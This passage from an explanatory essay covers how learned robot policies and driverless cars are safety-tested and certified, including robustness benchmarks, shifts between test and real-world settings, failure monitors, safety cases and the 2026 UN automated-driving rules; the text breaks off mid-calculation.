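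In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng and colleagues combined search with importance sampling. They trained the simulated cars around a driverless car to make dangerous manoeuvres when these were most likely to matter. Ordinary reinforcement learning does badly at this because nearly all driving is uneventful and the rare useful moments are hard to pick out, so they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. Because the method tracks how unlikely each manoeuvre is in real traffic, it can weight the crashes and estimate a crash rate, which adaptive stress testing alone doesn't do.

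*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* reports testing its method with a real automated car on physical test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. It reports that the method evaluated the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would. At the upper end, 275 million miles of driving would shrink to 2,750.

The speed-up depends on a good model of how people drive and on a correct judgement of which moments are critical. If the car's cameras fail on an empty road in low sun, the method may discard that moment as uneventful, and the estimate will then omit the crash that follows. The virtual traffic can also do only what its designers made possible.

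Waymo's evidence about deaths has a similar gap. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software into the simulations. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software would avoid most fatal crashes of the kind human drivers have. But these crashes include only mistakes that humans make, so they probably include nothing like the San Francisco crash in which another company's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

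## Why a robot that passes in one setting can fail in another

Suppose the laundry robot also carries folded clothes from room to room, and a run counts as a failure if the robot drives into something. In ordinary homes it fails in 0.1% of runs. In homes with glass doors it fails in 10%, because its cameras look straight through the glass. If only 1% of the maker's test runs involve glass doors, the overall failure rate in testing is

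0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.2%

If 20% of buyers have glass doors, and everyone uses the robot equally often, the rate after sale is

0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 10% ≈ 2.1%

The same robot now fails ten times as often. If it runs once a day, the average wait for a collision is almost three years for a buyer without glass doors and ten days for a buyer with them.

The maker probably wouldn't discover this beforehand. In a trial with the maker's mix of homes, only one run in 1,000 would end in a collision with a glass door, so 300 runs have about a 26% chance of including at least one. There is a 55% chance that all 300 runs succeed. The maker could then correctly calculate and report a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence, yet sell a robot that fails at twice that rate.

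The bound is wrong for the buyers because it applies only to the mix of homes in the trial. Let qᵢ again be the failure rate within setting i, also called its conditional rate. If wᵢ is the setting's share of test runs and uᵢ its share of runs after sale, then

rate after sale − rate in testing = Σ (uᵢ − wᵢ) qᵢ

Running more trials with the same mix of settings doesn't shrink this difference. It disappears if each setting's share of the trials matches its share of use after sale, which makers seldom know, or if the robot fails equally often in every setting. Learned policies' failure rates still vary widely between settings.

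### What one change can do

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves bowls, groceries and other objects according to a written instruction. The best policies succeed in well over 90% of runs. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten policies that had learned these tasks and changed one thing at a time without retraining them. Three of the policies had these success rates:

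| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Noise in the images | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Position of the external camera | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |

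The three policies perform about equally well in the first row, but UniVLA almost always fails after the camera moves, and π0 almost always fails if the arm starts in a different pose.

Some of those camera moves were large, up to twice the original distance from the scene, but a small one can make a real robot fail. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports a policy that succeeded in 49 of 50 runs on five simple tasks, but in only 11 of 50 after the researchers rotated the camera by about 13 degrees. Dimming the light from about 300 lux to 27 reduced its successes by only three, all on one task, sweeping a cylinder. Yet that task held up best when the camera moved, so the testers could not have ranked the tasks by robustness using a single disturbance.

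The position of the objects matters just as much. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) tested π0.5, a newer model than π0, on picking up groceries in simulation. The model succeeded in all 200 runs with the original layout. Its success rate fell to 91% when the item was 7 centimetres from its usual place, and to about 60%, 40% and 10% at 14, 21 and 28 centimetres. Fei and colleagues found a similar pattern. Extra objects on the table barely affected several of the policies, but moving the target did, which suggests that they had learned where the target usually stood more than what it looked like.

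Newer policies do better, though unevenly. *StellaVLA* (2026) reached 85.1% across all seven kinds of change, about ten points above the policy it was compared with, but was only 0.1 points ahead when the layout changed. On real robots, the policy in *WLA³* (2026) averaged 81.9% with new object positions, lighting and backgrounds, against about 66% for π0.5. Those figures are respectable for a robot that tidies up, but far too low for one that could hurt someone. Other benchmarks still show large gaps. In *X2Real* (2026), one policy fell from 53.9% in settings like those it was trained in to 34.3% in unfamiliar ones.

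All of these experiments measure whether the robot finishes its task, not whether it injures anyone. But they show that qᵢ can change by a factor of ten or more between settings that a buyer would hardly tell apart.

### When the change never reaches the policy

A policy can also pass a robustness test by ignoring the input that the test varies. In the LIBERO experiments, rewording the instruction reduced success relatively little, partly because the policies ignored the wording. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success on one group of tasks stayed about the same. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, because the policies tended to keep fetching the original object. In a home, a robot that did the same could bring the usual bottle when its owner had asked for a different one.

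Test software can also hide a weakness. Singh and Kanjilal describe a fault in the usual way of running a related benchmark, LIBERO-PRO. The benchmark changes the instruction inside a task's file, but the common software reads the instruction from the file's name, which stays the same, so a policy may never receive the new wording. The same fault can make a policy look worse than it is when the benchmark changes the goal but the policy still receives the old instruction. When an independent check gave π0.5 the correct instructions, its score on changed goals rose from 4% to 26%.

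Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, ran four policies on a real robot arm in a room at about 520 lux and again at about 45. They succeeded in 20 of 40 runs in the bright room and 19 of 40 in the dark one. But the images from the external camera were only 3% darker, and those from the wrist camera 19% darker, most likely because both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically. The experiment therefore hardly tested the policies on dark images. Forty runs per condition are also too few to rule out a drop of ten percentage points in the success rate. A certificate for operation at 45 lux would mean little unless it also named the camera and its settings.

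In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) varied the lighting for two simple tasks in a detailed simulator and concluded that the policies they tested were robust to the changes. One policy, π0.5, succeeded in at least 90% of runs under every kind of light. Another, π0, succeeded in 70% of runs in dim light and in none with strong shadows, but a regulator who relied on the general conclusion would have approved it too.

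### Limiting where the robot may work

The simplest remedy is to approve the robot only for a declared operational domain. If the maker excludes homes with glass doors and everyone complies, the failure rate is 0.1%. If a quarter of the households with glass doors buy the robot anyway, they make up 5 of every 85 buyers, and the rate rises to about 0.7%. Most of the benefit depends on whether someone checks compliance, or whether the robot can detect a glass door and stop itself from driving. A robot that could do this reliably might not need the exclusion.

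The limits also have to describe the conditions that affect the policy. For the laundry robot, "a normal home" is too vague. The declaration could cover floor surfaces, types of door, the heaviest basket, the people and pets present, and how far a camera may shift before someone must recalibrate it. For light, it could require image brightness and colour to stay close to those of the training recordings, a check Cowling recommends. An owner can't judge most of these conditions, so the robot has to measure them itself.

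Kim's *ROBOGATE* study gives a worked example of how a maker could find such limits. Its search, which concentrated simulated runs where the robot succeeded about half the time, produced a formula for the friction μ at which an arm has an even chance of moving an object of mass m kilograms:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

A 100-gram object needs a friction coefficient of about 0.43, and a 1-kilogram object needs about 0.82. (Kim's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which doesn't match the formula. At that friction, the underlying model predicts success in only about 39% of runs.) From results like these, Kim suggests operating limits, including friction above 0.49 and mass below 0.94 kilograms.

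Those limits would be far too loose for safety, because at them the robot still fails half the time. The underlying model predicts no more than about 95% success anywhere in the range tested. At low friction the arm mostly failed by running out of time, while above about 0.77 the most common failure was a collision. An operator who kept to high-friction objects would therefore see fewer failures, but a larger share of them would be collisions, which are more dangerous. Kim mapped a conventional program, whose behaviour changes fairly smoothly with weight and friction. A learned policy may have no such neat boundary, and some differences between settings, such as the presence of a glass door, can't be measured on a scale as weight and friction can.

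### Testing each setting separately

Testing by subgroup means estimating a separate failure rate, qᵢ, for each setting instead of one overall rate. Showing that a rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, and the maker must do this for every setting, so 20 kinds of home take 5,980 runs.

If the approval covers all 20 kinds together, the maker doesn't need a stricter test to account for testing 20 of them, because a robot that fails more than 1% of the time in any one kind has at most a 5% chance of passing there. A bad robot is more likely to be approved if the maker tests 20 kinds and then applies only for those with a clean record. A robot that fails 1% of the time in every kind has a 64% chance of passing in at least one. A regulator should therefore require the maker to declare the operational domain before the trial.

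This test would fail many good robots. A robot that fails in 0.1% of runs in every setting, a tenth of the allowed rate, has only a 0.25% chance of completing all 5,980 runs without a failure. A workable rule would have to allow a few failures and require more runs to compensate.

Testing separately in changed conditions can also reveal differences that tests in normal conditions miss. Barreiros and colleagues compared their policy trained on many tasks with policies trained on a single task, in both normal and changed conditions. Of three of the simpler simulated tasks, the policy trained on many tasks did clearly better on two in normal conditions and on all three in changed conditions.

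Makers with a smaller budget can oversample the hard settings. Suppose the maker of the laundry robot does half of its 300 runs in homes with glass doors. It will then see about 15 collisions with glass and almost certainly at least one. It can combine the results with the buyers' shares:

0.20 × (15/150) + 0.80 × (0/150) = 2%

For a country where only 5% of homes have glass doors, the maker can change the shares and estimate a failure rate of 0.5% without another run. But the evidence about ordinary homes is weaker, because 150 runs without a failure can only support an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate there.

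Once the maker knows which settings are hard, it will want to train the robot on them. Fei and colleagues did this with more than 20,000 additional simulated demonstrations. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from a new starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Training in more places also helps a robot in places it has never been, but the gains shrink. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), policies trained in 5, 25 and 2,500 simulated kitchens succeeded in 29.6%, 39.6% and 44.7% of runs in ten other kitchens. The hundredfold increase from 25 to 2,500 kitchens added only about five points.

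If the regulator publishes its list of hard settings, makers will train on that list, and a good score will be weaker evidence of how a robot will perform in settings that aren't on it. It would be sensible to keep some of the test homes secret and replace them regularly.

### Recognising the unfamiliar

A robot could also detect situations unlike its training and then stop or call for help. One way is to compare current images with the training recordings and raise an alarm when they differ too much. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops another method that needs no examples of failure. Many policies plan a short stretch of movement and replan before finishing it, so successive plans overlap. If the plans keep conflicting, the policy is probably failing. Agia also uses a model that processes images and text to check whether the task is progressing.

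Comparing successive plans can detect a failure when the policy keeps changing its plan. The robot in front of the glass door keeps the same plan because its cameras show an open passage, so the comparison would miss its error. The LIBERO policies that kept fetching the soup may have been just as consistent.

Unfamiliar conditions also aren't necessarily dangerous. In Cowling's experiment, the policies did about equally well in the bright room and the dark room, although the external camera's pictures of the bright room differed more in colour from the training recordings. A monitor that compared colours might have raised a needless alarm in the bright room.

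When unfamiliar situations are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 runs involve something unfamiliar, and the monitor catches nine of them but also stops 5% of the ordinary runs. Every 1,000 runs, it will raise about 59 alarms, of which about 50 are false, so many owners would switch it off.

Wan and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a way to set the threshold. The maker runs the monitor on cases with known outcomes, records how large its errors were, and adds a margin that would have covered most of them. This gives a statistical guarantee if new cases resemble the recorded ones. In an unfamiliar home they may not, and then the owner loses the guarantee when it is most needed. Some methods in the survey also limit how often the robot may ask a person for help. This keeps the demand on people manageable, but a robot in a difficult home may reach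 its limit early.

### Settings that are on nobody's list

A maker can easily test a robot on glass doors once somebody has thought of them. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate how much a list leaves out. If a maker visits n homes and f kinds of home turn up exactly once, the chance that the next home is of a new kind is roughly f/n. With 30 such kinds among 200 homes, about 15% of buyers would live in a kind of home the maker has never visited. This estimate covers only the differences that visitors record. If they record only floors and stairs, glass doors won't make a home count as a new kind.

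A long record doesn't rule out such gaps, as Waymo learned when its taxis drove past stopped school buses.

Generated scenes can widen the search for failures. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, edited pictures of a robot's workspace and used a video model to predict what the policy would do there. The team checked predictions of ordinary performance against more than 1,600 real trials. The predicted success rates were too low, but they correctly ranked the kinds of change by how much they reduced performance, with unfamiliar objects reducing it most and distracting toys least. To test safety, the team generated scenes that combined a hazard with an ambiguous request, such as "pick up the bottle" when one of the bottles was unsafe. It found potentially dangerous behaviour and reproduced examples on real robots.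 This is an easy way to find problems before anyone gets hurt, although a model used to generate hazards will miss some for the same reason people do.

Combinations are a worse problem, because items on the list that are harmless alone may cause failures together. If a home has ten relevant features with five variants each, there are nearly 10 million combinations. Testing each one for ten minutes would take one robot about 186 years. Kim's 10,000 simulated runs on one arm, if arranged as a grid over eight factors, would cover only about three values of each.

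A tester might hope to predict the combinations from single changes. If two changes acted independently, the success rate s under both would be

s(both) = s(first) × s(second) / s(neither)

If the two effects were independent, OpenVLA-OFT's success rates of 76.7% with noisy images and 77.1% with changed objects would imply about 61% with both. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on this policy, with 2,000 runs each, and it consistently did worse than this assumption would imply. Testing a few dozen well-chosen scenes can cover every pair of variants at least once, which is a good way to find pairs that nearly always cause a failure. These tests would probably miss a combination of three, such as a child reaching in just as glare hits the camera and the towel slips.

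### People who get used to the robot

The shares uᵢ also depend on the robot, because people change what they do around it. In the robot's first week, a family may keep well away from it. After months without an accident, they may sort socks in the basket while the arms are working. If hands are in the basket in one run in 10,000 at first and in one run in 500 later, and the robot injures a hand in 1% of those runs, injuries rise from 1 to 20 per million runs, even though the policy, the home and every conditional rate stay the same.

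A good safety function may speed up people's adaptation to a robot. Children who discover that the robot freezes when they step in front of it will make a game of it and test its stopping distance more often than any laboratory would. Adaptation can also make the robot safer, as when an owner puts stickers on a glass door after the robot has run into it. A short trial can't show a regulator whether adaptation will increase or reduce the risk, because the participants are new to the robot and know that someone is watching, so the trial measures only how they behave in the first week. Longer trials would help, but at least some participants would have to live with the robot until the novelty wore off.

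### One policy in thousands of homes

Robots that run the same policy share its weaknesses, so a single circumstance, such as low winter sun or a popular new detergent bottle that looks like a drink, can make many of them fail together. Human mistakes are mostly independent. If one cleaner walks into a glass door, the others are no more likely to do it that day.

Two fleets of 10,000 robots, with each robot doing one run a day, can have the same average failure rate but very different worst days. In one fleet, every robot fails independently in 0.1% of its runs, so about ten fail on an average day and very rarely more than 20. In the other, all the robots succeed on 999 days out of 1,000 and all fail on the remaining day. Those 10,000 failures would overwhelm a hospital or repair service that can handle ten cases a day.

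After 100 days and a million runs, the second fleet still has a 90% chance of a clean record. Because all the robots succeed or fail together, that record would contain only 100 independent observations, one for each day, and would support an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. If the runs were independent, the bound would be three failures per million. For failures with a shared cause, a regulator should therefore ask how many different days, seasons and kinds of home the record covers, as well as how many hours.

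Dividing the market among several policies would limit the damage only if they failed under different conditions. Fei and colleagues tested ten policies, and the success rates of all ten fell by at least 44 percentage points when the arm started in a new pose. The policies had learned from the same kind of demonstrations, and several were versions of one model. The same could easily be true of robots from competing makers.

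## The safety case: an audited argument instead of a pass mark

A safety case combines evidence into a structured argument that a robot is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the laundry robot, the evidence might include measured stopping distances, 299 harmless runs with a dummy hand, a simulator that gets most things right and a list of homes where the robot shouldn't work. No single test result will settle whether the robot is safe. An assessor judges the whole argument and can reject it even if the robot passed every test.

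### The parts of a safety case

The claim is what the maker wants the assessor to accept. The evidence is test results, calculations and records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and the assumptions are whatever the maker takes for granted in that reasoning. Makers usually break a large claim into smaller ones that are easier to support.

For the laundry robot, the main claim might be that it seriously injures someone no more than once per million hours of use in its operational domain. A sketch of the rest could look like this:

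| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The arms never strike or grip hard enough to injure anyone seriously | Force and speed measurements; a line-by-line check of the supervisor | The limits also protect a small child |
| A broken part doesn't defeat those limits | Failure rates of sensors and brakes; tests with deliberate faults | The parts fail independently |
| The policy does no serious harm within the limits, for example with hot tea or a lit stove (weakest step) | Staged scenes for each known hazard; simulated scenes | The list of hazards is complete, and real homes resemble the staged ones |
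| The robot works only in homes that fit its operational domain | Trials of the check it makes during set-up | Owners don't override the check |

The claim about force holds for any policy because the supervisor blocks every command outside the limits. The staged scenes give no comparable guarantee about real kitchens. A learned policy has no line of code that keeps towels away from the stove, so the maker has to assume that the robot will behave in real kitchens as it did in the staged scenes.

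Showing a failure rate below 1% for each of 40 such hazards would take 11,960 clean runs, which is 83 days of continuous testing at ten minutes per run. To convert those results into injuries per million hours, the maker would still need to know how often each scene occurs in real homes.

A safety case can be weak overall even if every step looks convincing, because doubts about the smaller claims add up. If the main claim depends on ten smaller ones and the assessor is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% if they are independent, and could be as low as 50% if they aren't.

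### What the UN rules require for driverless cars

Road vehicles are the fullest example of this approach. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree common vehicle rules under the UN, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Both cover systems that do all the driving while switched on. According to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring in service.

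The EU had already moved in this direction with its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles. The regulation requires documents from the maker in addition to tests because these systems are complex, according to its recitals on EUR-Lex.

Under the UN rules, the maker must first describe the operational domain, including the roads, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft GTR, adds that the maker must run a safety management system from development until after deployment, with periodic internal and external audits. The system determines, for example, who may stop a release and what happens when an engineer reports a hazard. An auditor checks whether the procedures exist and people follow them.

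This kind of audit produces evidence about a company, and only indirectly about its cars. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the American car industry, objected in its comments on the draft that regulating processes doesn't establish a minimum level of safety performance. That's true, since a company can follow good procedures and still build an unsafe car. But a company with no procedure for handling hazard reports is unlikely to have a trustworthy safety case.

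The authority next assesses the maker's test methods. The rules call for a mixture of simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Simulation can cover many dangerous situations, track tests can repeat a few of them with a real car, and road tests include things that nobody thought to simulate. The authority has to judge whether each environment is credible, meaning that its results are evidence about the real car and that the maker understands the limits of that evidence. For instance, the assessor will learn that a simulator draws wet skin wrongly only if someone has compared its images with a real camera's images of wet skin.

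The Alliance complained that the draft went too far here by requiring even the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulation. Its more serious objection was that the draft did not specify how much validation is enough. Makers must deal with "reasonably foreseeable" situations, and the Alliance argued that without a benchmark, the list of situations to test has no end.

The authority then assesses the safety case and may run its own tests. In the draft GTR, each country could choose whether to run these confirmatory tests. The Alliance disliked that the draft didn't precisely define the test scenarios, but the advantage is that a maker can't train its policy on a test it doesn't know about.

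A few confirmatory tests can refute a maker's claim much more easily than they can support it. Suppose the maker claims that its car fails in one run in 1,000 in a given situation, and the authority runs 20 tests. If the car fails twice, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because a car that good would fail two or more times in only about one in 5,000 sets of 20 tests. If the car never fails, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

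The overall standard is that the system must be free of unreasonable risk. As "a general concept", it must also be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Other requirements are more specific, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but Sidley notes that the draft GTR sets no quantitative limits. Late changes to Regulation No. 185 were mostly to numbering and wording, though GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) also lists changes to the requirements on fallback and data recording.

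### One set of requirements in two legal systems

The forum adopted two instruments because countries approve cars in different ways. Regulation No. 185 belongs to an agreement of 1958 among countries that mostly use type approval. GTR No. 26 belongs to an agreement of 1998, which also includes countries where makers certify their own vehicles. The technical requirements are meant to match, but the legal effects are quite different:

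| | Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides before sale | A type-approval authority | Whoever national law names; in the United States, the maker |
| Effect abroad | Other countries applying the regulation accept the approval | None |
| When it binds makers | Once it is in force and a country applies it | When a country puts it into national law |

Countries that vote for a GTR are expected to start a national process for adopting some or all of it. If a country concludes that it can't, it sends the forum a written explanation, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). China told the drafting group that its own regulation builds on the GTR with more detailed provisions. Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not adopt the text.

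One obstacle is that American vehicle standards must be objective, so that a maker can determine for itself whether a car complies. The Alliance argued that a duty to write a safety case can't meet that test and would fit better in a separate regulation on documents and reporting. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and opened a public docket in July 2026. Possible chapters include safety cases and safety management systems.

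Reports differed on when the rules would take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that they would do so in roughly one month, and the law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* predicted a similar timetable for the GTR. The secretary of the UN working party behind the rules told AFP that he expected January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

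January is the right date for Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments on 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force six months later unless more than one-fifth of the parties object before then. It was not yet in force in early December 2026, but should be at the end of January 2027. CTV News reports that there are 62 parties, so at least 13 would have to object, which is unlikely because the June vote was unanimous. The notification came five weeks after the vote, which may be where the "one month" came from. The GTR didn't need this waiting period because, according to NHTSA, the vote itself established it. However, the GTR doesn't bind manufacturers until a country writes it into law.

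Regulation No. 185 will probably take effect before its official guidance is adopted. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists March 2027 for possible adoption of the guidance, which is meant to help authorities in different countries apply the rules consistently.

### What "safe enough" can mean

A safety case needs a main claim, and "no unreasonable risk" is too vague to be one without some measure of what is reasonable. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) finds that earlier UN and EU rules consistently define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline, but are weaker on the criteria for accepting a risk.

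The safety standard depends on which human driver the vehicle is compared with. In Britain, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, proposed three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. In its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government prefers the competent and careful driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured this standard and 39% opposed it.

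Manufacturers can make the idea testable in at least two ways. The draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* accepts comparison with a reference driver, comparison of behaviours, or a mixture of the two, without favouring any of them.

A reference driver is a simple model of a person. Suppose the model driver takes t = 1 second to react and then brakes at a = 7 metres per second squared. From speed v, the distance needed to stop is

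d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 50 kilometres an hour, this comes to about 28 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the driverless car must stop in time, because the model driver would. If the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the model driver would still be doing about 37 kilometres an hour on impact, so a collision at that speed would not count against the car. The method gives clear results for sudden braking but is much less useful for deciding whether a car should have expected a child to follow a ball into the road.

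The behavioural approach resembles a driving test. British officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a comparison with someone good enough to start training as an examiner. But a short driving test works for people partly because examiners can assume, for example, that someone who stops for a child in a red coat will also stop for one in a green coat. The LIBERO experiments showed that a learned policy can fail after a change that a person would hardly notice, so a good test performance is weaker evidence of how the policy will behave in other conditions.

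The British government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but left it out of its draft. Britain will have too little driverless traffic in the next few years to show whether a car meets such a target, and collision statistics are available only after the car has been authorised.

Another possible standard is a positive balance of risk, which means that the roads are safer overall with the new vehicles than without them. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how to estimate the risk by adding up scenarios:

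R = Σ eᵢ × pᵢ × cᵢ

Here eᵢ is how often scenario i occurs, pᵢ is the probability that it ends in a crash, and cᵢ is how bad the crash would be. Total risk can fall even when the risk to one group rises. Suppose human drivers would kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians over some distance, and driverless cars would kill 30 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 70, but pedestrian deaths would double. Under the draft British principles, makers should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

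The last option is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means the maker keeps adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. The idea is familiar in British workplace law, and the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales also discussed it for driverless cars. Suppose a better grip sensor would halve the laundry robot's rate of serious injuries from one per million hours to one per two million. A robot that works two hours a day for five years runs for 3,650 hours, so the sensor would prevent about 0.0018 injuries. If the sensor adds $30 to each robot, that's about $16,000 per serious injury prevented, and the maker should obviously fit it. At $3,000, it's $1.6 million, and people could reasonably disagree.

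### A robot with no human counterpart

Human benchmarks work best where people already do the job, hurt others at a known rate and have to meet a standard of competence. Driving and surgery roughly meet these conditions. Folding laundry doesn't, because nobody licenses people to do it or records how often they injure others. That injury rate is presumably close to zero, so a strict human benchmark would rule out almost any robot. Some robot failures also have no human equivalent, such as mistaking a wet hand for a sleeve or collapsing onto a child when the battery runs out.

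A positive balance of risk is possible in principle. An older person who no longer carries baskets downstairs is less likely to fall, and the maker could count the falls prevented. The maker would need good data on such falls, though, and the regulator would have to accept that the owner gets the benefit while a visiting grandchild bears some of the risk. A related French principle, GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good as existing ones. It would suit a second generation of laundry robots but not the first, which has no predecessor to be compared with.

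Reducing risk as far as practicable is the easiest standard to use, because it compares the robot with a safer version of itself. The maker can use a dummy hand to test a sensor's effect without knowing how often the robot will injure someone in real homes. But a very dangerous robot would meet this standard if nobody could make it safer at a reasonable price. A regulator would therefore also need to set a maximum injury rate, such as one serious injury per million hours, even though trials before sale can't fully prove that a robot is below it.

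It could also add prohibitions that apply whatever the average risk, such as never handing scissors to a small child. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) cites a similar proposal by Koopman and Widen, which treats safety as meeting a set of constraints, only one of which is sufficiently low risk. For household robots, this combination seems more workable than searching for a human equivalent.

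### Why accept an argument at all

A safety case can establish what no single test could. For example, the bound of one hand injury per million runs came from combining tests on a dummy hand with an estimate of how often people reach into the basket. The bound holds only if the dummy behaves like a real hand and the estimate is right for the robot's buyers. The safety case states both assumptions, so an assessor can challenge them before sale and monitoring can check them afterwards.

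Fixed tests also tend to assume a particular design. UN News reports that the forum had to amend roughly 90 regulations at the same session so they would still apply to automated vehicles, including those without ordinary driver's controls. Household robots vary even more than cars, and a test written for a wheeled robot with two arms would make little sense for a humanoid.

### Makers who argue for their own products

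The company that writes the safety case also wants to sell the robot, and it chooses which evidence goes in. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer group, told NHTSA that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It asked for the agency or independent experts to check them.

The draft GTR included an independent review, but according to the Alliance it did not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers who are organisationally separate from the developers, because it argues that outside reviewers would be hard to find and would need access to trade secrets. An internal reviewer can catch honest mistakes, but is in a poor position to block a product that the company has spent years on. An outside reviewer paid by the maker has the same problem to a lesser degree, which is a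 good reason to let the authority choose the reviewer.

Fear of lawsuits can also make safety cases less candid. The Alliance worries that American plaintiffs could obtain safety cases and use them in court, and it wants legal protection for internal safety analyses. That protection would benefit its members, but the concern has some merit. A maker that writes down its doubts about a policy helps the assessor and also any future plaintiff, so its lawyers will prefer a more confident document. But broad protection would make it harder for injured people to find out what the maker knew.

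UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, offers a partial remedy. It requires a safety case for the system's whole life cycle, as McGeorge and Glomsrud note, and it calls for independent assessment. It sets no pass mark for the product, but it lists the topics a safety case must address, so a maker can't simply leave out an awkward one. An assessor still has to judge whether the maker's answers are good enough. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that UL 4600 and ISO 5083 fill a gap left by older standards, which deal with component failures and functional shortcomings but are insufficient for highly automated driving. UL 4600 isn't limited to cars, so the maker of a laundry robot could use it voluntarily.

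### Assessors who lack the skill or the data

The Alliance claims that no jurisdiction can yet assess safety cases in the depth the draft GTR called for. It also complained that the draft didn't specify how qualified auditors must be or how often they must visit. As an industry group, it has an interest in lighter checks, but governments have found problems too. In September 2026, Britain submitted a paper, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), pointing out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa.

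Learned driving systems make the assessor's job harder. Japan has raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. If such a car hits someone, investigators may be unable to tell whether it failed to detect the person or detected them and misjudged what they would do. They may also find it difficult to reproduce the error. Japan proposed that the drafting group first identify the issues and then consider whether these systems need separate requirements.

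The assessor may also not get all the information. Britain has looked at whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the car, so that a supplier wouldn't have to repeat the assessment for every car model. Its paper warns that companies could then withhold information and that legal responsibility could be unclear. Household robots could face the same problem if their makers buy the policy from an AI company and never see how it was trained.

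The shortage of skills doesn't support the Alliance's conclusion that authorities should audit documents under self-certification instead of deciding before deployment. An authority that can't understand a safety case before sale won't understand it in an audit afterwards, when the cars are already on the road. A better response is to train assessors, share their experience and check more claims physically. The UN forum has started sharing experience through a series of workshops on applying the rules, which first met in October 2026. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, argues in comments on draft rules that an audit isn't enough to show that a car obeys another country's traffic laws, and wants authorities to check this by driving the car there.

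### The hazard that nobody wrote down

An assessor reading a safety case can find a bad argument about hot tea, but has no argument to check if the maker never considered that hazard. Before the San Francisco robotaxi crash, a safety case could have been tidy and well supported yet wrongly treated pulling over as safe after any collision.

Definitions can leave things out too. In May 2026, the group Sentient Futures proposed that the UN rules should count animals as road users. Officials replied that the rules already listed animal behaviours that a driving system must deal with, and some wondered whether a car would have to respond to insects. They agreed to discuss the proposal further. Similarly, a safety case for a household robot might cover its "users" but omit pets, such as a cat asleep in a laundry basket.

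One way to look for omissions is to have a second team list the hazards without seeing the first team's list. Suppose the first team finds 40 hazards and the second finds 30, of which 24 are on both lists. The second team has found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it found 60% of all hazards, its 30 imply a total of

40 × 30 / 24 = 50

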